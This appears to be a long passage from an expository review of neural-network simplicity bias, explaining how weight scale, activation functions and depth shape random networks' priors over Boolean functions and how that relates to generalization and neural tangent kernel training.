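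### Why ReLU networks do not become chaotic in this way

Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their analysis because ReLU's outputs have no upper limit, so q may never settle. However, the effect of σ_w on a ReLU network's prior follows from a scaling argument.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number a never changes the thresholded function. In a network with biases, multiplying all the weights by a and the biases in each layer ℓ by a^ℓ multiplies the weighted sums in that layer by a^ℓ, so the sign of the final output stays the same. Increasing σ_w with σ_b held constant is therefore equivalent to keeping the weights as they were and shrinking the biases, more strongly in each successive layer. In the limit of very large weights, the thresholded function is that of a ReLU network without biases.

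That limit is far from uniform. Without biases, the correlation map for ReLU is

ρ_next = [ √(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ ] / π

and σ_w does not appear in it. The right-hand side exceeds ρ whenever ρ is below 1, so every layer brings different inputs closer together in direction. Two strings with zero correlation reach 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden-layer vectors of any two inputs all point into the same corner of the space. One ReLU layer is enough to raise the correlation of opposite strings from −1 to 0, and the restriction to odd functions never arises.

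When σ_w² exceeds 2, each layer of a ReLU network increases the distance between two inputs, but it lengthens their vectors by at least the same factor, and the angle between them still shrinks. Only the angle affects how often a random network gives the two inputs different labels.

In their 2019 paper on perceptrons, Mingard and colleagues proved that, after enough layers, correlations also rise with depth in wide ReLU networks with biases. They sampled networks of increasing depth and found that each of the two constant functions approached a probability of one half. Depth therefore pushes ReLU networks towards the ordered extreme, whatever the size of the weights.

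### Too little bias and too much

An appendix to the same 2019 paper tests whether chaos accounts for Yang and Salman's result. The researchers sampled random tanh networks on seven-bit ±1 inputs and ranked the functions by frequency. They set σ_b = 0 for the chaotic regime and σ_b = 10 for the ordered regime. As they added layers, the bias weakened in the chaotic regime but remained in the ordered regime, where the constant functions took up more and more of the probability. They concluded that with enough depth the prior becomes degenerate in both regimes, "either by becoming unbiased, or too biased".

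The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not cleanly compare weight sizes, because its two regimes differ in σ_b. Removing the biases also restricts the network to odd functions, which excludes constants. At ordinary weight scales, σ_b = 10 is so large that the biases outweigh the inputs in the first layer, and the outputs would be nearly constant even in a shallow network. The appendix also gives Yang and Salman's setting as σ_w = 4, while theirs is σ_w² = 4, but this doesn't affect the argument because both values are well inside the chaotic regime.

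Small weights alone do not make a tanh network produce constant functions. An ordered tanh network also needs biases to push all its outputs towards the same value. Without biases, and with σ_w below 1, the weighted sums shrink towards zero, where tanh is almost linear, and a linear layer leaves correlations unchanged. The network then behaves like a perceptron at any depth and favours single-bit functions, as in the three-bit example with weights near zero.

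Chaotic weights with moderate biases give an intermediate case. For erf with σ_w² = 4 and σ_b² = 0.1, the map has a stable fixed point at about ρ = 0.20, and with enough depth every pair of different strings converges to it. In the infinite-width limit, each constant function would appear about once in 100,000 draws, versus once in 3×10^38 under a uniform prior. A plot of P(f) against LZ complexity would show a strong simplicity bias.

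However, this bias would be of little use for learning. Since all pairs of strings have the same correlation, swapping the labels of any two strings doesn't change P(f), which therefore depends only on how many of the 128 outputs are 1. The function that copies the last input bit, with the table 0101…, is as likely as a patternless table with 64 ones. After seeing the labels of some strings, a learner with this prior would predict the more common label for all the others. It would do no better than chance on a target that copies one bit.

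At infinite depth, the prior in both regimes no longer relates a string's label to the labels of similar strings. The prior can relate these labels usefully only if the network has limited depth or its weights are close to the boundary, where the original similarities between inputs persist through many layers.

### How fast the bias disappears

The proof establishes the limiting prior but not how quickly the bias disappears as a network moves further into the chaotic regime, a question Mingard and colleagues describe as "still open". The depth scale of Schoenholz and colleagues doesn't settle it, because it gives a rate for correlations between pairs of inputs, while P(f) depends on all the pairs together.

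When all the correlations are very small, the conversion is simple. To first order,

P(f) ≈ 2^(−m) [ 1 + (2/π) Σ s_i s_j ρ_ij ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs, ρ_ij is the correlation of their outputs, and s_i is +1 or −1 according to the label that f gives to input i. A function gains probability by giving the same label to positively correlated inputs. In the limit of infinite width, the correction shrinks at the same rate as the correlations.

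We can apply the formula to erf networks with σ_w² = 4 and no biases, counting one string from each opposite pair. For a function that copies one bit, the correction is about 0.9 at 32 hidden layers, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. The correction roughly halves with every four additional layers, and at 64 layers the function is only about 0.4% more likely than a typical odd function.

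This does not settle the question for the networks that experimenters usually sample. At ten layers, the correlation between neighbouring strings is still about 0.2, and hundreds of such pairs contribute, so the higher-order terms dominate. The remaining bias also depends on how far σ_w is past the boundary. For tanh networks without biases, Caesar gives ln χ ≈ (σ_w² − 1)²/3 just above σ_w² = 1. At σ_w² = 1.2, the gap between two similar inputs therefore grows by only about 1.3% per layer, so a ten-layer network barely separates them. Caesar's theory extends the calculation to finite width, but it covers distances between inputs, not the probabilities of functions. For networks of moderate depth and width, the strength of the remaining bias has to be measured by sampling.

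## The defence that weakening the bias tests the prior-based account

Valle Pérez and Louis, two of the three researchers behind the 2018 experiment, later measured the remaining bias with Chris Mingard and Henry Rees. In their 2025 paper, they accept that large weights weaken the simplicity bias of tanh networks, and they use this to test the prior-based account. If the prior explains why networks generalize, then weakening the bias by increasing σ_w should make them generalize worse.

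### A way to vary the bias

The earlier evidence, including the group's own, showed that ReLU networks have a strong simplicity bias and that they generalize, but some other property of the networks could be responsible for the generalization. The usual way to find out is to change the suspected cause and see whether the effect changes. This was hard to do with ReLU networks because their prior barely depends on σ_w.

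In a tanh network, changing σ_w can weaken the bias while the layers, units, activation, training data and training algorithm stay the same. The network can still express every Boolean function of seven bits, so differences in performance can't come from differences in what it can represent. The prior-based account predicts more errors on simple targets as σ_w grows, and little change on very complex targets, where a preference for simple functions doesn't help. ReLU networks provide a comparison.

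Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why overparameterized networks generalize at all, not why one well-functioning network does a few percentage points better than another, which may depend on details of training. But their networks made many more errors on simple targets at σ_w = 8 than at σ_w = 1. This result needs explaining, because even at σ_w = 8 a random network is strongly biased toward simple functions.

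### Counting functions by complexity

This is because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are 2^K binary programs of length K, so roughly 2^K functions have a shortest description of K bits, and each extra bit doubles that number. Among functions with 128-row tables, about half have the maximum complexity and about a quarter are one bit below it.

Suppose that each function of complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−aK), where a measures the strength of the bias. The probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K is then

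P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

At a = 1, the falling probability of each function cancels the growing number of functions, so P(K) is flat. If a is below 1, the number of functions grows faster than the probability of each one falls, so most random networks compute complex functions, even though any given simple function is still more likely than any given complex one. At a = 0.75, half of all random networks compute functions within four bits of the maximum complexity.

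An idealized example illustrates the effect on learning. Suppose a learner sees 64 of the 128 rows, and the target has complexity K_t. The target fits the data and has prior weight 2^(−aK_t). There are about 2^128 functions of near-maximum complexity, with a combined weight of 2^((1−a)128). Each has a chance of 2^(−64) of matching all 64 labels by luck. The target therefore outweighs the complex functions that fit by chance only if

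64 > aK_t + (1 − a)128

The table applies this condition to several values of a and compares functions of 28 and 128 bits.

| a | One 28-bit function versus one 128-bit function | All 128-bit functions versus all 28-bit functions | Largest learnable K_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 times as likely | equally likely | 64 |
| 0.75 | 4×10^22 times as likely | 3×10^7 times as likely | about 43 |
| 0.5 | 10^15 times as likely | 10^15 times as likely | none |
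| 0 | equally likely | 10^30 times as likely | none |

At a = 0.5, each simple function is still a million billion times as likely as each complex one, but learning even the simplest target takes more than 64 labels. With a = 1, learning a target takes one label per bit of its complexity. With a smaller a, the first 128(1 − a) labels only offset the number of complex functions. That is 32 labels at a = 0.75 and 64 at a = 0.5.

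In the Supplementary Information to the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues isolate the effect of the number of allowed functions by using a learner that gives each one equal probability. The learner sees 100 of the 128 rows, which leaves 2^28, or about 270 million, functions that fit. The researchers went through all of them and discarded those above a chosen LZ complexity. The error was lowest when this cutoff equalled the target's complexity, and above that it grew roughly in proportion to the cutoff. Standard learning theory predicts this pattern, since its upper limit on the error grows with the logarithm of the number of allowed functions. If a cutoff of K bits allows about 2^K functions, each additional bit raises the limit by ln 2/100, or 0.7 percentage points.

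### The measured priors

Mingard and colleagues measured P(f) and P(K) by drawing 10^8 of their ten-layer tanh networks at each of σ_w = 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8.

At σ_w = 1, the ranked frequencies follow Zipf's law and nearly coincide with those of a ReLU network. P(K) is nearly flat, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low LZ complexity as one of high complexity. From about σ_w = 1.5, P(K) visibly shifts towards complex functions, and at σ_w = 8 complex functions dominate. Adding layers to a chaotic network has a similar effect to increasing σ_w.

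At σ_w = 4 and σ_w = 8, no function appeared twice, so the samples do not show how frequent each function is. P(K) can still be measured because many different functions share each level of complexity.

The flatness of P(K) at σ_w = 1 depends partly on the complexity measure. Describing a 128-row table never takes much more than 128 bits, but LZ complexity reached 179 in a sample of random tables because the measure stretches the upper end of the scale. The number of functions at each LZ level therefore doesn't grow exactly as 2^K. The contrast between small and large σ_w depends less on the measure. Mingard and colleagues repeated the analysis with two others, the imbalance between 0s and 1s in the table and the length of the shortest Boolean expression of a standard form. The curves differed in detail, but under both measures P(K) for the chaotic network was much closer to that of random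 tables than P(K) at σ_w = 1 was.

Treating all functions of the same complexity alike also hides exceptions. In the five-bit version of the experiment, the function that outputs 1 when the last two input bits are equal never appeared in 10^8 draws, even though its truth table simply repeats 1001. This function is the parity of two bits with 0s and 1s swapped, so it is a mild case of the conflict between short descriptions and low degree. The counting argument describes the prior's behavior on typical functions at each level of complexity, but a particular simple target can be much harder to learn than its complexity suggests.

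The researchers found the same shift toward complex functions on images of handwritten digits. They could not compute LZ complexity for these functions, so they measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images that have a differently classified point nearby. In 20,000 draws of a ten-layer network, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 greatly increased the probability of functions with a high ratio.

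### Where the figure of 10^25 comes from

The factor of 10^25 that Mingard and colleagues estimated for the simplest functions at σ_w = 8 is smaller than the corresponding factor at σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 1 network closely follows Zipf's law, under which the most common function is about 4×10^36 times as likely as the average function. The larger weights therefore reduce this advantage by eleven or twelve orders of magnitude and leave about 25.

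The 10^25 figure is an extrapolation, because the simplest functions never appeared in the sample. The researchers divided P(K) by the number of functions at each complexity to get an average P(f). They had no data for low complexities from the σ_w = 8 network, so they extended a straight line fitted to the logarithm of P(K). They estimated the number of functions from random tables and the fact that exactly two functions, the constants, have the lowest LZ complexity. They call the approximation "rather crude", but it gets some support from five-bit networks, where 10^8 draws cover much more of the range. In those networks, the constant functions appeared at σ_w = 8 and P(K) grew exponentially.

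The figure allows a rough estimate of a. In the idealized model, the simplest function is about 2^(128a) times as likely as the average function. Since 10^25 is about 2^83, a is about 0.65. With 64 labels, the largest learnable complexity would then be about 30 bits, less than half the limit at a = 1.

However, the bias terms may account for much of the 10^25. The sampled networks had them, and the supplement gives their scale σ_b as 0.1σ_w in one place and 0.2σ_w in others. Because σ_b grows with σ_w, the correlations between inputs never fall to zero, whereas they do in the proof of the uniform limit. In a very wide, very deep and strongly chaotic network, these biases maintain a correlation of roughly 0.03 to 0.1 between every pair of inputs, which is enough to make each constant function between 10^21 and 10^30 times as likely as the average function. A preference that comes from equal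 correlations is of little use for learning, as in the earlier erf example with moderate biases.

The trained networks had no bias terms at initialization, so their priors differed somewhat from the measured ones. Mingard and colleagues report that other values of σ_b made no substantial difference to the properties they studied, particularly after training.

### A claim about strength

These measurements change what the disagreement with Yang and Salman is about. Finite chaotic networks are far from the uniform prior of the infinite-depth limit, so a ten-layer network at σ_w = 8 still has some simplicity bias. But defending the prior-based account this way means accepting that a simplicity bias alone is not enough. The 2018 upper bound on P(f) does not fix the value of *a*, and a network with *a* well below 1 satisfies the bound while mostly computing complex functions, so the account now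 adds the requirement that *a* be close to 1.

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues described a bias "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. They strengthened this to "exactly counteracts" in the published abstract. The data support the earlier wording better, since P(K) is only nearly flat and its shape varies with the complexity measure.

The word "exactly" also implies that a stronger bias would be harmful, because the network would have trouble finding the complex functions needed to fit some data. The experiments do not test this, because the researchers found no way to make the bias much stronger. Reducing σ_w below 1 leaves P(K) almost unchanged and slightly weakens the bias, as the network becomes nearly linear. The group's 2019 paper suggests a possible method, since deep networks with very large σ_b put more and more probability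 on constant functions.

A network that favours simple functions must give complex ones less probability than a uniform prior would. Sampling can show this with four-bit inputs, because there are only 65,536 possible functions. At σ_w = 1, many complex functions appeared much less often than once in 65,536 draws, the rate expected under a uniform prior. The bias is a handicap when the target is one of these functions, so the defence depends on the targets that people care about being simple. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that standard image data sets are simple.

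### The reviewers' questions

In the published *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the replies, one reviewer asks where the transition to chaos lies in these experiments and whether anything special happens there. The reviewer points out that earlier work on infinitely wide networks had already found that the best settings agree with those signal-propagation theory predicts.

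Mingard and colleagues reply that the transition is sharp only at infinite depth, where it occurs at σ_w = 1 for tanh. At ten layers the crossover is broad, with P(K) staying approximately flat below σ_w = 1 and deviating appreciably only at σ_w = 1.5. They expect the deviation to begin closer to 1 in deeper networks. This fits the correlation calculations, in which each layer of a slightly chaotic network separates similar inputs by only about a percent.

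The reply makes the prediction more specific. If the prior explains generalization, ten-layer networks should generalize gradually worse as P(K) shifts toward more complex functions, and a network with σ_w just above 1 should do about as well as one with σ_w just below 1.

The same reviewer also asks what the argument adds to kernel theory, which already predicts the errors of very wide networks. In that theory, a network learns a target well if a few eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues can express it. Mingard and colleagues answer that kernel calculations give the size of the error but don't explain why a network and a task should match. They argue that explaining the match requires considering all the functions the network could have learned but did not, as the counting argument does.

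Another reviewer rejects the paper because nobody uses a network with seven inputs and layers of 40 units in practice. The researchers compare their network to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism that keeps the essential behaviour and that physicists can analyse. They add that their small network can still fit 64 labels in a vast number of ways, so the same problem arises as in a large one. This is a good defence of using the small network to test the counting argument, but it doesn't establish that P(K) is flat for large modern networks, which nobody can sample this thoroughly.

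### The argument in terms of rank

Mingard's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, restates the result in terms of *a*. In the ordered regime, *a* = 1. In the chaotic regime, *a* is below 1, so the prior cannot offset the growing number of functions, and generalization is poor.

The thesis also restates the argument without a measure of complexity. If about 2^K functions have complexity K and simpler functions are more likely, a function of complexity K has a probability rank R of about 2^K. A prior that falls as 2^(−aK) then falls as R^(−a). Zipf's law is the case a = 1, and the slope of a log-log plot of probability against rank measures the exponent a directly.

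Mingard and co-workers sampled convolutional networks, transformers and other architectures on small sets of inputs and found Zipf's law in nearly all of them. For 20 inputs there are only about a million possible functions, so 10^8 draws can reach them all and the result needs no extrapolation. In ten-layer tanh networks on handwritten digits, the Zipf exponent a fell towards zero as σ_w increased to 5. According to the thesis, kernels whose eigenvalues fall quickly enough produce Zipf's law, and the smaller exponents went with flatter spectra. The flattening that Yang and Salman calculated and the fall in a therefore appear to be two descriptions of the same change.

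A theorem in the thesis considers a Bayesian learner that sees the labels of a fixed fraction of a very large set of inputs. Its prior on the function ranked R is proportional to R^(−a). If a is below 1, the error on unseen inputs cannot fall to zero, however large the set, even with the most helpful ranking possible, which puts the target first and the functions most similar to it next. With half the inputs labelled, the minimum error rises from about 10% for a = 0.75 to 29% for a = 0.5.

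The error comes from near misses, which are functions that match the target on every labelled input but differ from it on some of the rest. Each near miss has a lower prior than the target, but when a is below 1 their number grows faster than their prior falls, so their combined prior exceeds the target's. The 64-label example leaves out near misses, so its limit of 43 bits at a = 0.75 is too high for a learner that has to get every unseen row right.

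A prior can also be useless even when its bias has the right strength. Mingard shows that the uninformative prior of a very deep network, which has the same correlation between every pair of inputs, follows Zipf's law if that correlation is at least one half. Mingard concludes that Zipf's law is necessary but not sufficient for good learning. Performance also depends on which functions rank highest, and the highest-ranked functions differed between fully connected, convolutional and residual networks given the same images.

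## The view that architecture sets a preferred complexity, which need not be low

Mingard and colleagues describe a tanh network with large weights as having too weak a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) instead describe its bias as different. In their view, every architecture has a preferred complexity, shared by nearly all the functions it computes with random weights, and simplicity bias is the case in which that complexity is low.

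This view consists of three claims: a network's components determine its preferred complexity, random networks already show this preference before training, and a network generalizes best on targets close to that complexity. Yang and Salman would accept the first claim, and the prior-based account already includes something like the second. The third is new because it implies that large weights should improve generalization on complex targets.

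### How complex random networks are

Teney and colleagues studied networks with two real-valued inputs. They drew random weights and biases, ran each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs, and treated the 4,096 outputs as a greyscale image. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, weighted by each wave's strength. A second measure uses polynomials instead of waves, and a third applies Lempel-Ziv compression to the outputs after rounding them to ten levels. The three measures were correlated across random networks.

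They drew the weights uniformly from a standard range multiplied by a factor α. Between layers of equal width N, the weights then have variance α²/N, so α has the same role as σ_w.

Random ReLU networks produced simple images at every depth and weight scale, with almost no variation from one draw to the next. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight scale. Other components also had an effect:

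| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| GELU and Swish (smooth relatives of ReLU) | Low, with a slight rise for large weights or many layers |
| Greater width | None |
| Layer normalization (rescales each layer's values to a fixed mean and spread) | Removes the dependence on weight scale |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity near its minimum at any depth |
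| Multiplicative interactions (multiply two internal signals, as attention does) | Raise complexity, even with ReLU |

Transformers, the networks behind language models, combine several of these components, so Teney and colleagues repeated the measurement on an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. They drew random weights, gave the model one random token (a word or piece of a word), and generated 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token. They averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 such sequences. Because GPT-2 normalizes its layers, they varied the factor by which each normalization multiplies its output, rather than the weights.

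At the default setting the sequences were fairly simple, and they became more complex as the factor grew. Replacing GPT-2's GELU activation with tanh or sine raised the complexity, while ReLU lowered it. The bias of a random transformer therefore also depends on scale and activation. However, repetitive output from an untrained model is only indirect evidence about what a trained one would learn.

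### Training on targets of different complexity

To test their third claim, Teney and colleagues trained four-layer networks on three versions of a task. The input was a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum modulo M was at most M/2. As one integer runs through its range, the label goes through 1.6 cycles for M = 10, 2.3 for M = 7 and 4 for M = 4, so a smaller M gives a higher-frequency target. They changed the networks' preferred complexity with a prefactor, a constant that multiplies the input of every activation. This works like a larger σ_w but leaves the weights at their usual size, which avoids some side effects on training.

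ReLU networks learned only the M = 10 version. They fitted the training data for the other two but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions with the right prefactor. For Gaussian activations, the best prefactor grew as the target became more complex, as the third claim predicts. But networks with some activations failed at every prefactor, so matching the target's complexity is not enough for generalization.

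In a second experiment, the training labels depended on both a handwritten digit and the brightness of a band beside it. A network could do well by learning either one, but the band was simpler. Small prefactors led networks to rely on the band. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate prefactor and fell at larger ones.

These results are consistent with the counting argument, according to which no network can learn a typical complex function from few examples. The modulo targets are complex only in the sense of having high frequencies, since a one-line program computes each of them. Relatively few functions vary rapidly and regularly, so a network biased towards them can learn the right one. A bias towards functions with long descriptions would not help, because there are far too many of them.

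A control experiment supports this reading. Teney and colleagues built a network whose random functions contain all frequencies at equal strength, and trained it on 40% of the pixels of a photograph. The network fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random.

The idea of one preferred level also fits poorly with the measurements on Boolean functions, where random tanh networks at σ_w = 1 compute functions of every LZ complexity about equally often. Teney and colleagues measured real-valued outputs on a plane, while P(K) describes outputs after thresholding. A smooth function that stays close to zero can have a complicated pattern of signs. An architecture's preferred complexity therefore depends on the measure used.

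### Architecture or starting point

Teney and colleagues argue that a network's architecture is the common cause of its complexity before and after training, and that the function it starts from does not itself make the trained network simple or complex. As evidence, they trained ReLU networks on high-frequency waves and then on lower-frequency ones. The high frequencies disappeared with enough further training.

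The initial weights matter more for tanh networks, because the preferred complexity depends on the size of the weights and large weights can stay large. In the photograph task, the average weight size changed surprisingly little during training. Teney and colleagues also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, while tanh networks kept some of the complexity they had gained. A tanh network that starts with large weights may therefore still favour complex functions late in training.

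Contrary to this explanation, trained ReLU networks varied somewhat with the initial weight scale, although random ones did not. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing a network that starts with large weights. That difficulty could also affect tanh networks.

### Learning the bias from the data

If the best bias depends on the target, ReLU should be a poor choice for some kinds of data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by searching for a better activation function for each of more than 20 data sets. They represented the activation as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out data. They then fixed the curve and trained new networks with it.

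On four standard image-classification data sets, the learned activation functions improved little on ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, which practitioners already use.

The results changed when the network had to output the class as a single number instead of choosing among ten options. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer rose from 53.1% to 57.2%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the accuracy of networks with four hidden layers rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. In this version of the task, networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate, unlike in classification.

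ReLU networks also tended to do worse than decision trees on 16 tabular data sets, the kind found in spreadsheets, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between these data sets and was low for some. On 22 algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, one activation learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Complexity accounts for only part of these gains. On SVHN, networks with ReLU and with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. A learned activation can also help on one data set and reduce accuracy on another. The one learned for numerical prediction on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 57.6% on the same task with handwritten digits.

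In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small transformers. The new activations made training two to three times as fast on four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic. Few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the specialized networks did worse than a standard transformer. On a collection of children's stories, accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Standard transformers are therefore much closer to the best available design for language than for arithmetic. The study varied the activations but not the initial weight scale, so the experiment on untrained GPT-2 is more direct evidence about scale.

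### Complex targets and parity

Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-bit function. The networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 both did poorly on the most complex targets. The third claim of *Neural Redshift* implies that the σ_w = 8 networks should have done better on these targets, since their random functions are mostly complex. In the supplement, Mingard and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the error from each prior, and for the most complex targets this limit is lower at σ_w = 8. But the σ_w = 8 prior spreads its extra probability for complex functions over so many of them that it hardly helps to identify the right one.

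Parity has a short description, but networks can generalize poorly on it. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ_w = 1 on 16 of the 32 rows of the five-bit parity function, the networks made more errors on the unseen rows than random guessing would.

A learner that copies the label of the nearest labelled row shows how this can happen. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so every row has the opposite label from its five nearest neighbours. If 16 random rows are labelled, about 98% of the unseen rows have at least one labelled neighbour, so this learner would be wrong about 98% of the time. A bias towards low degree also amounts to assuming that similar inputs have the same label, but a network's errors are less extreme because it combines information from many rows.

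With seven bits and 100 of the 128 rows, the networks did learn parity. Copying the labels of neighbouring inputs would fail there too, so they must have found something closer to the rule itself. The networks also generalized poorly with five bits and well with seven on the table that repeats 1001, the negated parity of two bits. The supplement suggests that the larger training set is part of the reason. This fits the counting argument, in which a target with half the prior probability needs roughly one more label, so networks can still learn a target with a low prior if they have more labels.

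Transformers have similar weaknesses. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent work on Boolean functions that depend on only a few of their input bits, including parities. Because transformers have an extreme simplicity bias, researchers could construct data sets on which these models fail to learn from noisy data.

### Why every bias must fail somewhere

Failures of this kind are unavoidable because, by the no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning, all learners have the same error on unseen inputs when it is averaged equally over all possible targets.

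For Boolean functions this follows because, of all the functions that fit the known labels, half give 1 on any unseen row and half give 0. Any prediction for that row is right for exactly half of the possible targets, so a ReLU network, a chaotic tanh network and a coin toss all have an average error of 50%.

Any learner that beats chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others, but it can be only very slightly worse on each. After seeing 64 of the 128 labels of a seven-bit function, a learner that always chooses one function can get every row right for at most 2^64 of the 2^128 targets, or about one in 2×10^19, because there are only 2^64 ways to label the rows it has seen and it chooses one function for each. If it made no errors on these targets, its average error on the rest would need to exceed one half by only about 3×10^(−20). The theorems do not determine which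 targets the learner does worse than chance on. A network with a bias towards low degree does worse than chance on parity, by enough to be visible in an experiment.

The theorems do not favour simplicity over complexity either. They imply that a learner needs some assumption that fits its targets, and Mingard and colleagues point out that this assumption need not be about simplicity. Suppose a learner is given only the fact that exactly 32 of the 128 outputs are 1. This rules out all but about one function in 2×10^8, although most of the remaining functions are complex. The learner can then predict 0 for all inputs and be correct for about three-quarters of them.

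### Selection and the charge of circularity

If success depends on a match between a network's bias and its data, then the close match between commonly used networks and common data needs explaining. An obvious explanation is that researchers tried many activations, weight scales and types of layer, and kept the ones that generalized. Teney and colleagues think this search explains the popularity of ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization. They add in later work that researchers arrived at these designs by trial and error, largely on vision tasks, so it is not a coincidence that ReLU suits image classification.

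The prior-based account looks circular because practitioners select architectures that work. If they kept ReLU because ReLU networks generalized, then explaining that generalization by a well-suited prior seems to mean only that networks chosen for generalizing well do generalize well.

But selection explains why people use these networks without explaining which property makes them succeed. Simplicity bias may be that property, and one can measure it in random networks without training or labels. The measurement could have found the same prior in ReLU networks and in tanh networks with large weights, in which case the prior could not have explained any difference in how they generalize.

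This reply is convincing only to the extent that the prior predicts results that the selection of successful networks did not already guarantee, and *Neural Redshift* makes few such predictions. In the paper's formal version, the complexity of a trained network is an increasing function of the complexity of a random one, but that function is unknown, so one can't calculate which architecture will suit a given target. One can predict only that more complex targets need larger prefactors, which results on the three modulo tasks confirmed.

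The 2025 experiments are weaker evidence on this point, because researchers already knew that neural networks performed poorly on tabular data, regression and algorithmic tasks. Teney and colleagues consider it an open problem to predict, before training, how well an architecture fits a data set.

Success on data that played no part in the selection is better evidence. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, provably have a bias that suits tabular data. Selection on images may therefore have produced a bias that is useful well beyond them. Still, ReLU networks tended to do worse than decision trees on the 16 tabular data sets, which suggests that this bias is not the best one for every kind of data.

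The circularity problem also has an older form. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that people commonly justify an inductive bias by its earlier successes. But inferring future success from past success is itself an inductive step, so choosing a bias by experience requires another bias. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for Occam's razor. The prior-based account can leave this problem open because it takes the simplicity of common data sets as an observed fact and is meant to explain why networks find the simple functions behind them.

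To answer the charge of circularity, the account must be able to predict errors for networks that nobody selected. A test would be to measure the priors of untuned architectures, use P(S) to rank them on new data sets, and only then train them. Tanh networks with large weights are a partial test, since practitioners rarely use them. Poor generalization alone would be weak evidence, because such networks might do badly for many reasons. Stronger evidence would be errors that follow the pattern predicted from the measured priors, growing as P(K) shifts and occurring mainly on simple targets.

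## The view that training, not the prior, explains failure at large weights

A network's initial weights determine both its prior and how its outputs respond when gradient descent adjusts the weights. With large initial weights, this response can be useless for learning. On this view, a tanh network with large initial weights generalizes badly because of how it trains, and its weaker simplicity bias is a side effect of those weights. The argument is clearest for very wide networks, where a formula gives the trained network's output on any new input.

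### The output of a trained wide network

Suppose a network initially computes the function f_0, and gradient descent then reduces the squared error on training inputs x_i with labels y_i. One small step changes the output at any input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

Here η is the step size, and K(x, x_i), the neural tangent kernel (NTK), is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x_i) with respect to all the weights. K(x, x_i) is large if the weight changes that raise the output at x_i also raise it at x. In an infinitely wide network, each weight moves so little that K stays constant throughout training.

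Let X be the list of training inputs, y the list of their labels, and x* a new input. A step changes the training outputs by −ηK(X,X)(f(X) − y) and the output at x* by −ηK(x*,X)(f(X) − y). The change at x* therefore equals the change on the training set multiplied by K(x*,X)K(X,X)^(−1). This factor is the same at every step, so it also relates the total changes. Training moves the outputs on X from f_0(X) to y, which gives

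f(x*) = f_0(x*) + K(x*,X) K(X,X)^(−1) (y − f_0(X))

With a single training example (x, y), the formula reduces to f(x*) = f_0(x*) + r(y − f_0(x)), where r = K(x*,x)/K(x,x). If r is close to 1, training changes the output at x* by almost as much as it changes the output at x. If r is zero, the output at x* stays at its random initial value.

The formula also holds if one trains only the last layer, but K is then the conjugate kernel.

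### What remains of the initial function

Rearranging the formula separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the starting point:

f(x*) = K(x*,X)K(X,X)^(−1) y + [ f_0(x*) − K(x*,X)K(X,X)^(−1) f_0(X) ]

The first term is the prediction of a network that starts from zero output. The bracketed term is the part of f_0 that training fails to remove. It equals the error that a network starting from zero output would make at x* if it were trained on the values of f_0 on X.

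Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved that the bracketed term, the part of f_0 that remains after training, makes predictions worse on average. If f_0 is random with mean zero, the expected squared error equals the error of a network that starts from zero plus the average squared error in learning f_0. Since f_0 is drawn from the network's own prior, a prior that favors simple functions helps here too. A simple f_0 can be inferred from its values on the training set, so training removes most of it everywhere, but a chaotic f_0 is unpredictable away from the training inputs, so it remains at those other inputs.

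The size of f_0 also matters. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies f_0 by 2^L but doesn't change its signs or the factor K(x*,X)K(X,X)^(−1). The part of f_0 that survives training therefore grows by a factor of 2^L, while the labels stay the same size. So large weights can harm a ReLU network trained with squared error even though P(f) has not changed.

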